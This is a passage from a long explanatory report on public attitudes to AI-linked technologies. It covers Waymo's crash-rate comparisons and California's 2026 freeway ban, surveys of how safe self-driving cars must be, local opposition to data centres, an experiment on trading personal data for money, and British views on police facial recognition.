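The 82% comes from Waymo, Google's sister company, which provides more than half a million driverless taxi rides a week in American cities. Its own analysis covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers. That is about 182 crashes over the whole distance instead of 1,023. The cars had 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, about 3 instead of 58.

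The figure for human drivers is an estimate, because nobody can observe how people would have driven on the same trips. Waymo starts with police crash records and mileage for passenger vehicles in the areas where it operates, excluding freeways. It then raises the injury rate, because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since dense areas have more crashes. For both human drivers and its own cars, it counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

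These choices affect the result. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction 74%. Comparing a fleet's crashed vehicles with the number of human crashes would be a bigger error, since most crashes involve more than one vehicle. In 2022, Americans had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. A fleet exactly as safe as the average driver would look nearly 80% worse if researchers compared its rate of crashed vehicles with the first figure.

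Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues published an earlier version of the analysis, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, in a peer-reviewed journal, and Waymo releases the data so that others can repeat the analysis. In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American car insurers, published an outside check, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*.

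The researchers used crash reports that companies had sent to the federal government between 2021 and 2024. Companies had to report even minor scrapes, so the researchers read each report and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. Only 22% of the 736 crashes met that standard. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of them in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had. For injury crashes, the reduction was 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

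The results for individual cities agree less well.

| City | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction in injury crashes, according to Waymo | Reduction in police-reportable crashes, according to IIHS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 35% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | None (4% more) |
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 76% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 71% |

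The two analyses count different crashes and cover different years, and 64 crashes are too few to divide reliably among four cities. The estimated benefit also depends heavily on the human benchmark. In the table, Waymo's crash rate varies little from city to city, but the benchmark is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. Even so, the overall benchmark would have to be 5.6 times the true human crash rate for the benefit to disappear.

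The benchmark also includes people who drive drunk, tired or in old cars. To exclude drunk drivers, Waymo would need to know how many miles they drive, and nobody records that. A careful driver gains less from switching than the average suggests. If her crash rate is half the average, or about 1.9 crashes per million miles, Waymo's rate is 64% lower than hers, compared with 82% lower than the average.

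### The freeway ban of November 2026

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near San Francisco. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to drive around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that a driver's video of this incident spread on social media. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets and said the incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. The company kept testing its cars on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

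California had reason to punish Waymo for mistakes that hurt nobody, even though Waymo had prevented hundreds of injuries, because a regulator is supposed to act before people are hurt. The human benchmark leaves out freeways, so the 82% figure is little evidence of how safe the cars are there. Waymo had also paused its freeway service in May after similar incidents and made changes, but its cars kept entering construction zones. Cars with the same software can all misread a closure in the same way, whereas a human driver's mistake is usually an individual one.

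Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, gave Sataua another reason to doubt the safety record. Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so a car on the road today may differ from the ones that drove most of those miles.

An earlier accident suggests how much one visible failure can affect public opinion. In March 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The share of Americans who told the American Automobile Association that they would be too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in April 2018. The timing is consistent with the crash having caused the increase, but two polls cannot prove it. About 37,000 people died on American roads that year, and none of the other deaths received similar attention. *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) cites these figures. Their 2017 paper,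 *Psychological roadblocks to the adoption of self-driving vehicles*, had already named overreaction to accidents as an obstacle.

### How safe people want the cars to be

In three studies, Shariff and colleagues asked 4,566 Americans how safe a car would have to be before they would ride in it. Some people considered a self-driving car, and others considered a car driven by someone working for a ride-sharing company. In the first study, people said what percentage of the average driver's accidents the car would have to avoid. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver.

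The later studies instead asked what share of drivers the car would have to be safer than. In the third study, people on average wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers, but a human driver to be safer than only 68%.

This 79% is a rank, so it shouldn't be compared directly with Waymo's 82%. A car that is safer than 79% of drivers doesn't necessarily have 79% fewer crashes. Respondents may also have confused the two measures, because the second study explained safety to them as a reduction in their lifetime risk of dying in a crash and then asked them to answer with a rank.

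Another approach never asks people how much safer the cars should be. Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, told some participants in South Korea and China to imagine a future in which cars drove themselves, and asked others about ordinary cars. Both groups rated how acceptable various risks would be, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people. The researchers then worked out how low the risk had to be before a given share of people would accept it. The Chinese answers came from an earlier survey of 499 people by Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*

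Half of the Korean respondents would accept about one death a year per 100,000 people from human drivers, but only about one per 450,000 from self-driving cars. On average across several levels of acceptance, Korean respondents required self-driving cars to be 5.5 times as safe as human drivers in terms of deaths, and Chinese respondents required 4.7 times. For injuries, the figures were 4.0 and 2.4.

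Comparing the same answers with actual road deaths gives a far stricter requirement. South Korea's road death rate was 8.5 per 100,000, which is 38 times the risk that half of the Korean participants would accept from self-driving cars. In China, the actual rate was 376 times the accepted risk. But participants also wanted human driving to be much safer than it was, about 8 times in Korea and 90 times in China. Most of the stricter requirement therefore reflects unhappiness with road deaths in general. The rest is the extra demand on self-driving cars, which participants wanted to be four or five times as safe as the human driving they would accept.

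Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, which makes them about 5.6 times as safe by that measure. That would satisfy the average participant in either country on injuries. It is unclear whether the cars would also meet participants' standard for deaths, because Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries. The samples were not representative and participants had no experience of self-driving cars, so their answers are at best a rough guide to what American passengers would accept in 2026.

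Strict safety requirements can themselves lead to deaths. In 2017 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, estimated that allowing self-driving cars once they are 10% safer than the average driver would save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years than waiting for them to be nearly perfect. The people who died because of the delay would be as hard to identify as the people the cars saved. RAND's estimate depends on people being willing to ride in the cars. Liu and colleagues object that cars only slightly safer than human drivers would still have many crashes, and that the reaction could put people off using them.

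### Why equal safety is not enough

Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, complained in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect automated vehicles to be "flawless" while "quietly accepting" human drivers' record. This double standard has several possible reasons, some of them sensible.

Giving up control may help explain why people want any driver to be better than average, but it does not explain the gap between 68% and 79%. Passengers in a self-driving car can't brake when they see a danger, and since Starr's work in 1969 researchers have thought that people accept less risk when they have not chosen it. But passengers in an ordinary taxi can't brake either, and the Americans in the third study still demanded less safety from a human driver.

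Drivers also compare self-driving cars with themselves. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) describes research suggesting that calling a self-driving car "safer than the average driver" fails to persuade people because most think they drive better than average. In the first American study, the median respondent thought that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. Those who rated their own driving more highly also demanded more safety from self-driving cars.

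Shariff and colleagues tested whether correcting this overconfidence would change how safe people require self-driving cars to be. They told half of the participants in the third study that people tend to overrate themselves. These participants then ranked their own driving about 12 percentage points lower and asked for less safety from human drivers, but their demands of self-driving cars did not clearly change. Overconfidence is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the stricter standard.

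Distrust is a better-supported explanation. Liu and colleagues had Chinese and Korean students imagine riding with a taxi driver or in a self-driving car, both as safe as the average human driver. Students trusted the self-driving car less (5.4 out of 10 compared with 6.4 in the Chinese sample) and found its risks less acceptable. Lower trust statistically accounted for the lower acceptance, and fear did not. Fear mattered more when the Korean students said whether they would ride. The students answered all these questions together, so the study cannot show that distrust came first. They also may not have believed that the cars were equally safe.

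In a follow-up, Korean students read about a self-driving taxi that was five times as safe as a human-driven one. On average, they found the risks of the two equally acceptable but were more afraid of the self-driving taxi (5.4 compared with 3.5). If people can accept a risk they fear, a poll about fear will underestimate how many would tolerate the cars.

Passengers have some reason to doubt the figures, since the best-known ones come from a company that sells rides. An independent check like the one from IIHS helps, but IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo because other companies do not publish their driverless mileage. Reimer thinks companies would earn more trust by being open about the cars' limitations, including their reliance on remote staff when they run into difficulty.

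Promises of safety can also make a failure feel like a betrayal. In research that Shariff and colleagues describe, people awarded more damages to victims of a fire caused by a smoke alarm than to victims of one caused by a refrigerator. People also preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working to one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. They accepted almost twice the total risk to avoid being hurt by something meant to protect them. A crash by a car sold as safer than a human driver may cause similar anger. Blame may also spread further, because the company responsible for one crash also drives its other cars.

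Finally, pedestrians and other drivers share the road with these cars without having agreed to it or getting a ride in return. This imposed risk is probably not the main objection, because pedestrians and cyclists would then be among the cars' strongest opponents. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* cites a 2018 study in which they instead viewed the cars more favourably than regular drivers did. They may have noticed how much they stand to gain. In Waymo's analysis, its cars injured pedestrians in 7 crashes, compared with an expected 93 for human drivers.

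### Riders and non-riders

Passengers cannot learn from riding how safe self-driving cars are, though riding should reduce their wariness if it comes from inexperience. By Waymo's figures, its cars prevent 3.1 injury crashes per million miles, or about one every 320,000 miles. Someone who rides 500 miles a year would take about 645 years, on average, to avoid one injury crash, and the person spared might be outside the car.

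Passengers in a self-driving car usually experience an uneventful trip. A car only as safe as the average human driver would provide almost as many uneventful trips as a safer one, since it would go about 265,000 miles between injury crashes. A good ride may therefore make people more comfortable without giving them much evidence about safety. Shariff and colleagues mention many anecdotes of nervous passengers who quickly relaxed and then sometimes trusted the car too much, as one would expect if comfort depended on how the ride felt. Anecdotes are weak evidence, though, and the studies of how safe people require self-driving cars to be asked about cars that few participants could have tried.

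Comparing riders with non-riders in a city that has robotaxis would not settle the question, because the people who ride first are those who were already willing. In an invented city of 1,000 adults, 300 are comfortable with self-driving cars and 700 are wary. Half of the comfortable people and 5% of the wary ones try a ride.

| | Comfortable | Wary | Share comfortable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riders | 150 | 35 | 81% |
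| Non-riders | 150 | 665 | 18% |

A survey would find a gap of 63 percentage points between riders and non-riders even though no ride had changed anyone's mind. The gap would also shrink as more wary people tried the service, which could make riding seem less persuasive than before.

Interviewing the same people before and after their first ride would be better, as the Danish researchers did with ChatGPT. But news about a crash or a ban could change opinions in the meantime, and wary people who never ride would still be missing. A robotaxi company could instead offer free rides to a randomly chosen half of a group of volunteers and then survey all of them, including those who never used the offer. Comparing the two halves would show how the offer changed opinions. Dividing that difference by the difference in the share of each half that rode would estimate the effect of riding on people who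 rode because of the offer.

Comparing cities would be a weaker test. Residents of Phoenix, where Waymo has carried the public since 2020, are less self-selected than its passengers, because few people choose where to live based on robotaxis. But Waymo chose Phoenix, perhaps partly because it expected residents to welcome it. Living among the cars also differs from riding in one, because residents see them block a lane or stop in an odd place.

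## Data centres: local costs and distant benefits

Most of the benefit of data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI, goes to people who live elsewhere. A woman who lives beside one may hear its cooling fans at night, but her chatbot works no better than it does for someone a thousand miles away. If her county rejected the data centre and another accepted it, she would have the same chatbot without the noise.

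Every town can therefore have a good reason to refuse a data centre that would benefit the country. Suppose one brings each of 1,000 towns a benefit worth $1 million and costs its host town $50 million. Together the towns gain a net $950 million, but the host loses $49 million. Its residents could understand this and still vote no, unless somebody paid them at least $49 million.

### What residents see and what they are promised

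Data centres can use a lot of land, water and electricity. Meta's complex in El Paso, Texas, covers 1,000 acres, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *New Poll Shows Most Texans Oppose Data Centers* (2026). Clark and Halsey (2026) report in *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?* that a Microsoft data centre in Iowa used 11.5 million gallons of water in one month of 2022, about as much as seven golf courses. It also used an estimated 110 gigawatt-hours of electricity, enough for about 100,000 homes.

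A data centre's effect on residents' electricity bills depends on who pays for new power lines. If a utility spent $200 million on lines for a data centre and split the cost equally among 400,000 households, each would pay $500. If the developer paid for the lines, the households would pay nothing for them. *Data Centers Are Spooking Americans* (Clark, Halsey and Alvarez, 2026) reports that some states now want assurances that consumers will not bear such costs.

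In return, developers promise tax revenue, construction work and some permanent jobs. *Manufactured Outrage*, a paper by the advocacy group Power the Future that argues for building data centres, puts their tax revenue in Loudoun County, Virginia, at $890 million a year and the resulting saving for the average homeowner at $3,000. Few places could expect as much, because northern Virginia has the world's densest cluster of data centres. Even in Loudoun, homeowners can easily overlook the gain, because they don't see the higher tax bill they would otherwise have had.

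In January 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 8,512 Americans about these effects. Many were unsure or had not heard of data centres.

| Effect of data centres on … | Mostly good | Mostly bad |
|---|---|---|
| home energy costs | 6% | 38% |
| quality of life nearby | 6% | 30% |
| local jobs | 25% | 15% |
| local tax revenue | 23% | 12% |

### Building in general and building nearby

In the October 2026 poll where ABC News asked whether AI is good or bad for society, about two-thirds of Americans opposed building new data centres in the United States, and even more opposed building them in their own communities. Three other surveys have separate questions about national and local construction.

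| Survey | Date in 2026 | In the US: support / oppose | Locally: support / oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| America Is All In (2026), a climate coalition | July | 43% / 34% | 35% / 44% |
| Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* | April | 37% / 51% | about 25% / 65% |
| ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026) | August | 31% / 33% (to train AI) | 26% / 46% |

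Opposition to a local data centre was 10 to 14 percentage points higher than to data centres in general. Local costs are a natural explanation for this gap, but they can't directly explain why so many people oppose data centres anywhere in the country. If two-thirds of Americans do, as the ABC poll found, moving a local data centre to another town would not satisfy most of its opponents.

Local opposition to data centres has grown quickly. According to Change Research, voters' support for data centres in their area fell from 51% in March 2025 to 36% in December and about 25% in April 2026. POLITICO's *Data center backlash builds as midterms near* (2026) reports that opposition to a data centre within three miles of home rose from 28% in January 2026 to 50% in October.

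The level of support is harder to establish than the trend. Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026) reports that a November 2025 YouGov poll found about 40% of Americans in favour of a local data centre and 32% against. In December, Clark and Halsey also used YouGov and found more than 60% of registered voters against. They had first told all respondents how much water and electricity the Iowa data centre used, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

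### Warehouses, landfills and nuclear plants

Residents also object to other large facilities. To find out how data centres differ, researchers at the University of Virginia randomly assigned 809 Americans to consider a data centre, a distribution warehouse, a nuclear power plant or a landfill within ten miles of their home. People liked the warehouse most, followed by the nuclear plant, the data centre and the landfill (Cole, 2026, *The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers*). A Gallup survey also found that more Americans opposed a local AI data centre (71%) than a local nuclear plant (53%) (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*).

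Participants also rated how much the facility would benefit them, their neighbourhood, their town, their state and the country. Data centres were the only facilities whose expected benefit grew with distance from home. People thought a data centre would do the country almost as much good as a nuclear plant, but would do their town less good than any of the other facilities. The benefit they expected for their town explained much of their willingness to accept the building.

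Jobs were part of the reason. When participants wrote down their thoughts, a third of those considering a warehouse mentioned jobs, always favourably. Only 15% of those considering a data centre mentioned jobs, and a fifth of that 15% were sceptical. Participants also thought data centre developers were the most likely of the four kinds of developer to break promises or harm the community to get ahead.

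An earlier YouGov survey, from November 2025, found more optimism about jobs. Nearly two-thirds of the 1,000 Americans surveyed thought a data centre would create long-term jobs, according to the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026). Its analysis found that the expected effect on local quality of life was nearly three times as important to people's support as any other factor, including electricity prices. But people who dislike the idea of a data centre will probably also say it would make the area worse to live in. The answers about support and quality of life may therefore partly measure the same thing, as with "value" and "benefit" in the German survey of AI scenarios.

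### Changing the offer

Several polls have tested whether different terms would win people over. The table shows net support, the share in favour minus the share against.

| Change in the offer | Net support before | Net support after |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety rules instead of no AI rules | −36 | +9 |
| Clean power instead of fossil fuels | −16 | +25 |
| Online banking and video instead of training AI | −2 | +18 |

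The first row comes from the AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached*, the second from Climate Power's *AI Data Center Research Brief Deck* (2026) and the third from ITIF. Only the first row reports a question about a local data centre. The AI Policy Institute and Climate Power are campaigning organisations whose results suit their causes. A poll that mentions one condition also makes that condition seem more important than it would in a real dispute involving many.

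Safety rules for AI would not reduce a data centre's noise, and a computer does not need more land because it trains AI. The first and third rows therefore suggest that people partly judge a data centre by its purpose. However, Change Research found that mentioning AI made almost no difference to answers about local construction. Perhaps most people now assume that a data centre is for AI unless told otherwise.

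Developers could also pay residents. The UVA National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) asked 2,642 Americans who did not support a local data centre what one-time tax rebate for every resident would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, which would cost $240 million in a county of 24,000 people. Among those with household incomes above $150,000, the median was $50,000.

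The survey had about 3,200 participants, so roughly 17% supported a data centre without any payment. If half of the others accepted $10,000, support would reach about 59%. These are stated preferences, and people imagining a negotiation with a technology company have an incentive to ask for more than they would accept. But 22% of non-supporters wanted more than $1 million, which in practice is a refusal.

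According to Power the Future's figures, the average Loudoun homeowner gains more than $10,000 in four years. A developer might win more support by paying the same sum as a visible rebate, though nobody appears to have tested this.

Public support for a data centre can also depend on who runs it. *How Sovereign Control, Decarbonization, and Energy Costs Shape Public Support* (Heering and Voeten, 2025) reports a conjoint experiment in Germany in which people strongly preferred German or European operators to American or Chinese ones. This effect was large even compared with the effect of substantial increases in electricity prices. The preference fits the explanation based on distrust, though Germans may also expect a domestic company to keep more of the profit in the country.

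### Disputes in Virginia and Maine

The Digital Gateway would have put up to 37 data centres near Manassas National Battlefield Park in northern Virginia. Its supporters had promised jobs and a larger tax base, according to devtake's *Virginia turned on data centers*. Sierra Club's *The Fight Over Data Centers* quotes a resident campaigning against data centres in the region: "We need to slow down and understand what those impacts are". The Spokesman-Review reports that the county board spent years in court defending the zoning changes the project needed, then gave up.

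Development Docket's *Virginia Voters Turn Sharply Against Data Centers* (2026) reports that the share of Virginia voters who would be comfortable with a new data centre in their community fell from 69% in 2023 to 35% in 2026. Support for tax breaks for projects that create at least 1,000 jobs fell from 61% to 37%.

Clark and colleagues report that the town of Jay, Maine, struggled to find another use for its mill site after the mill closed in 2023, and then approved a data centre there. In 2026 both chambers of the state legislature passed an 18-month moratorium on large data centres, which would have stopped the project. Governor Mills vetoed it, saying she would have signed a version that exempted Jay.

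Most people in Maine seem to have agreed with the legislature. A state poll covered in Pluribus News' *Data centers plunge in popularity as energy costs rise* found that 72% of voters opposed data centre construction. Jay had an empty industrial site and more to gain than most places, so its approval fits the idea that communities weigh what they would get, though a town government's decision doesn't show what its residents thought.

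### Messages about AI's environmental impact

Campaigners on both sides talk about the environment. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) tested the effect of such messages in an experiment with 2,142 American participants, published by the Institute of Labor Economics in Bonn. Some participants read that AI can save energy, especially in buildings, others read that its electricity use is comparable to that of whole countries, and a control group read neither. The researchers attributed each text to either a scientist or a journalist, but the choice of source made very little difference.

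| Change compared with the control group, in points | Positive text | Negative text |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI will be good for the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Belief that AI will be good for humanity | No clear change | −10.5 |
| Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies | No clear change | +5.4 |
| Support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |

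The scale for beliefs about the environment ran from −100 to +100. The control group, who read nothing, were slightly optimistic, with an average of +8.5. Reading one short text moved the average to about +29 or −21, depending on the text, so these opinions are probably not very firm. People who read any of the texts also rated themselves as less well informed about the subject afterwards.

Support for regulation changed much less. It was already fairly high, at about 42 on the same kind of scale, and people can want AI companies to follow environmental rules whatever they think AI's net effect will be. The negative text's effect on support for subsidies was statistically significant only with adjustments for participants' characteristics.

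The negative text made people more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity, while the positive text did not make them more optimistic. Brodeur and colleagues point out that the positive text was about buildings and the negative one about AI in general. The researchers did not ask anyone about a data centre near their home. Still, the result suggests that worry about electricity can lower people's opinion of AI, as well as the other way round.

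### Misjudgement, unequal shares or an objection to AI

Opponents may be mistaken about the effects of data centres. *Panic! At the Data Center*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece, blames misinformation and social panic, and points out that Loudoun is one of America's wealthiest counties. Operators say fears about water are overblown, but accept that worries about electricity are justified. Whether they are right about water matters because Public First's *The opposition to data centers* (2026) found that water use was the most important factor in which data centres people would choose to build, ahead of permanent jobs.

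Correcting such mistakes may not help much. Clark and Halsey gave a random third of their respondents the comparison with golf courses and another third the comparison with homes, and opposition stayed above 60% in every group. By contrast, the Rainey Center reports a net shift of 31 points towards support when voters learn that modern data centres recycle water. Learning that a data centre needs less water may persuade people more than a comparison does. But people are also poor judges of how much a fact has changed their minds, so the randomised test is stronger evidence. That test had no group that saw no figures, so it doesn't measure how much the figures themselves alarmed people.

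Others think people are really objecting to AI. In *UVA study says fears about data centers aren't really about data centers* (Kutner, 2026), Maura Austin, one of the University of Virginia researchers, says people are channelling their resistance into the buildings. They may have few other ways to express it, since counties hold hearings on buildings but not on chatbots. In Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town*, 44% of respondents said they would consider job losses from AI or automation and 27% said more local jobs, but 59% chose higher energy or water prices.

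The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* gives reason to doubt that dislike of AI is the main cause of opposition to local data centres. Between spring and summer 2026, opposition rose from 49% to 61%, while opinions of AI's effect on the country hardly changed. People who used AI more were much less pessimistic about it than people who used it less, but almost as opposed to a local data centre.

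| Use of AI in the past month | Expect AI to harm the country | Oppose a local data centre |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 64% |
| Light | 40% | 60% |
| Heavy | 29% | 60% |

Opposition to data centres should have fallen much further among heavy AI users if it were mainly a protest against AI. Clark and Halsey found that AI users were more supportive of data centres, but their sample was opt-in and dates from December 2025, so the pattern may have changed as the buildings became more controversial. The Annenberg figures are also evidence against inexperience with AI as the explanation, because heavy users already benefit from data centres and can keep doing so without living near one.

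The unequal distribution of costs and benefits explains more of this evidence than either alternative. Participants in Third Way's *What's in It for Me?* believed that data centres would benefit others but not them, and Cole's experiment found the same belief in a larger sample. That belief is reasonable where the developer offers few permanent jobs and leaves households to pay for the power lines. It is less reasonable in Loudoun if the tax savings there are as large as Power the Future claims.

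The industry replies that everyone depends on data centres. Its representative Levi told Pluribus News that they provide "essential digital infrastructure", and Daniel Castro, the president of ITIF, compares them to the highways that made cars useful. Even if both are right, this gives no particular town a reason to host one, because its residents can use the infrastructure wherever it is built. Developers have a better answer when they can name what the town will receive, as they could in Jay. But compensation is unlikely to win over everyone, since more than a fifth of the people the University of Virginia asked to name a price wanted over $1 million.

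## Privacy traded for money and for public safety

People who give a company personal data in return for a better service usually can't find out how likely the data are to leak. Economists call this uncertainty ambiguity, to distinguish it from ordinary risks, such as a bet on a die, where people know the probability of harm. Noise from a data centre is easier to judge, because a household offered $10,000 to accept one can visit an existing data centre and hear how loud it is.

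### A paid choice about personal data

In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) used real money to test whether ambiguity changes what people do. They recruited 610 participants from an online platform for paid tasks and asked about their age, gender, income, patience, generosity and appetite for risk.

Participants then visited an imaginary online shop. They could take a standard basket of products and earn 20 coins, or let an AI personalise the basket and earn 35. Fifty coins were worth $1, so choosing the AI earned them an extra 30 cents. To use it, they had to submit three pieces of personal data.

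In the next stage, participants could buy a product worth 150 coins to them from a seller that used an algorithm to set prices. The price was normally 100 coins, but rose to 130 if a participant's data had leaked to the algorithm, so a leak cost 30 coins, or 60 cents.

For some participants, the data at risk were their age, gender and income range. For others, they were their answers about patience, generosity and risk. A third, neutral group also submitted its data but faced no leak. Instead, anyone in it who used the AI entered a lottery with the same chance of paying 30 coins more. Because the financial risk was the same, any difference between the neutral group and the others should come from how people feel about a leak.

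The researchers told half of the participants that the chance of a loss was 30%. They told the rest only that it lay between 10% and 50%. The midpoint of that range is also 30%, so someone who thought every value in it equally likely would expect the same loss:

30% × 30 coins = 9 coins

Using the AI therefore brought in an average of 26 coins (35 − 9), compared with 20 for the standard basket. Even a pessimist who assumed the chance was 50% would expect 20 coins from the AI, the same as from the standard basket.

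| What participants risked by using the AI | Used it when the chance was 30% | Used it when the chance was 10–50% |
|---|---|---|
| A random surcharge | About 50% | 56% |
| A leak of their preferences | About 50% | 42% |
| A leak of their age, gender and income | About 50% | 34% |

When people knew the odds, the threat to privacy made no measurable difference to their use of the AI. About half turned down a bet that favoured them, probably because they disliked the risk of losing money. When people knew only the range of the odds, the threat of a leak reduced use of the AI by 14 or 22 percentage points. The neutral group used the AI about as much with vague odds as with known ones, so vague odds alone did not put people off.

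Erlei and colleagues suggest that people dislike leaks a little and that vague odds make them pessimistic. Suppose the threat of a leak bothers a woman as much as losing 4 coins would. At a 30% chance of a leak, the AI is worth 6 extra coins to her, which outweighs the 4, so she uses it. If she hears "between 10% and 50%" and fears that the truth is 45%, the AI is worth only 1.5 extra coins and she refuses. Someone equally pessimistic about a surcharge would still accept, because 1.5 extra coins is still a gain. The participants' feelings fit this account. Those who faced a leak reported a stronger sense of betrayal than those who faced the lottery, and the difference was about the same whether or not they knew the odds.

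Each of the six groups had only about 100 people, and chance can produce a gap of about 14 points between groups of that size. The result for preferences is therefore borderline, while the result for age, gender and income is firmer. The leak was also mild, since only a pricing algorithm received the data. People would presumably mind more if a stranger or an employer saw it.

### What people bid for certainty

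Before participants learned whether their data had leaked, they could bid up to 30 coins for a label that guaranteed no leak in a second round. The computer drew a price at random, and anyone who had bid at least that much bought the label at that price. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what the label is worth to them.

Verified privacy could be worth at most 15 coins, the difference between the 35-coin basket it made safe and the 20-coin basket that was already safe. But people who had used the AI bid an average of 17.7 coins for it, and those who had refused to use the AI bid 13.6. Erlei and colleagues conclude that users want verified privacy enough to overpay for it, and that companies could therefore afford to provide it.

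The bids are weaker evidence of concern for privacy than they seem, because the neutral group bid about as much to avoid a lottery that had nothing to do with privacy. People may have been paying for certainty of any kind. Bids could also range from 0 to 30, so participants who had no idea what to offer and chose the middle would have bid 15 however much they valued privacy. The change in bids after participants learned the outcome is better evidence that they cared about privacy. Those whose data had leaked raised their bids by about 3 coins, while those who had lost the neutral lottery hardly changed theirs.

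People whose data leaked in the first round were also far more likely than others to use the AI in the second. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people may grow used to leaks or give up resisting them. But the pattern could appear even if leaks changed no one's attitude, because only people who had used the AI could suffer a leak, and someone who chooses the AI once will probably choose it again.

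### The privacy paradox

The privacy paradox is the gap between how much people say they care about privacy and how little they do to protect it. *Balancing risks and benefits* (Kouloukoui, de Marcellis-Warin and Warin, 2025) analysed surveys of about 1,000 people each from 2018 and 2021 and found that 87% were worried about AI and privacy. Yet in field experiments that Erlei and colleagues review, many shoppers would not pay even slightly more to buy from a seller that protected their data better. People also tend to demand far more money to reveal a fact about themselves than they would pay to keep it secret.

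Some people say they would also give up privacy to save time. In *Public Perceptions Can Guide Regulation of Public Facial Recognition*, Kugler (2023) reports a survey in which Americans imagined arriving at an airport and choosing between a face scan and a passport check by an officer. Slightly more than half chose the scan when there was no queue for the officer, and three-quarters did when the queue was 25 minutes. The remaining quarter said they would wait in line to avoid the scan, but they may overestimate their resolve. In another study Kugler cites, only a quarter of people thought they would unlock their phone and hand it to an experimenter who asked for it, but almost everyone who was actually asked did so.

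People who behave this way may still be sincere about their stated concern. Customers can rarely tell which companies keep data safe, so they cannot reward the careful ones even if they want to. The label in the experiment removed this difficulty, and 80% of the people who bought the label went on to use the AI, compared with 43% of those who did not.

Ambiguity explains the paradox less well. Outside the laboratory, people almost never know the odds of a leak. If they behaved as they did in the experiment, this should make them cautious, yet they share data freely. Some earlier studies even found that people valued their data less when they were unsure who would receive it. Participants in Erlei and colleagues' experiment saw the range of odds and knew that any loss would come within minutes, while someone installing an app may never think about the odds.

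Others may share their data because they have given up on privacy. Perry and Ammari (2026), in *Normalized Surveillance in the Datafied Car*, interviewed 16 drivers of automated vehicles, which can film the cabin and record every journey. The drivers raised few privacy concerns specific to the cars. Someone who believes that companies already know where she goes gains little by refusing one more, so her decision to share is weak evidence that she thinks the trade is a good one.

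### Police facial recognition

People can't refuse a camera in the street as easily as they can refuse personalised shopping. Facial recognition software compares a face with stored images. Police in England and Wales use it in three ways: to identify suspects in footage after a crime, to scan passers-by for people on a watchlist, and to check someone's identity with an officer's phone.

Most people surveyed in the UK support police use of facial recognition. The Home Office's *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025) reports that 64% of a probability sample of 3,920 people supported it and 11% opposed it. A year later, Ipsos' *Public back the use of facial recognition for safer streets* found that 64% supported 40 new vans for scanning faces in public and 17% opposed them.

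Asking about benefit rather than support produces an even more favourable result, because people can see a benefit in something and still not support it. In the survey of 3,513 British adults that Modhvadia worked on, published as the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2025), 91% called facial recognition beneficial for policing. NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)* dates the interviews to November 2024, two months before the Home Office survey, so opinion is unlikely to have changed much in between. Both surveys used probability panels.

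Approval of live scanning depends heavily on where it is used. The table shows the share of people who told the Home Office it would be acceptable in each place.

| Place | Acceptable |
|---|---|
| Airports | 81% |
| Riots | 79% |
| Train and bus stations | 70% |
| Protests | 64% |
| Shopping centres and high streets | 61% |
| Hospitals | 44% |
| Schools | 38% |
| Residential streets | 37% |

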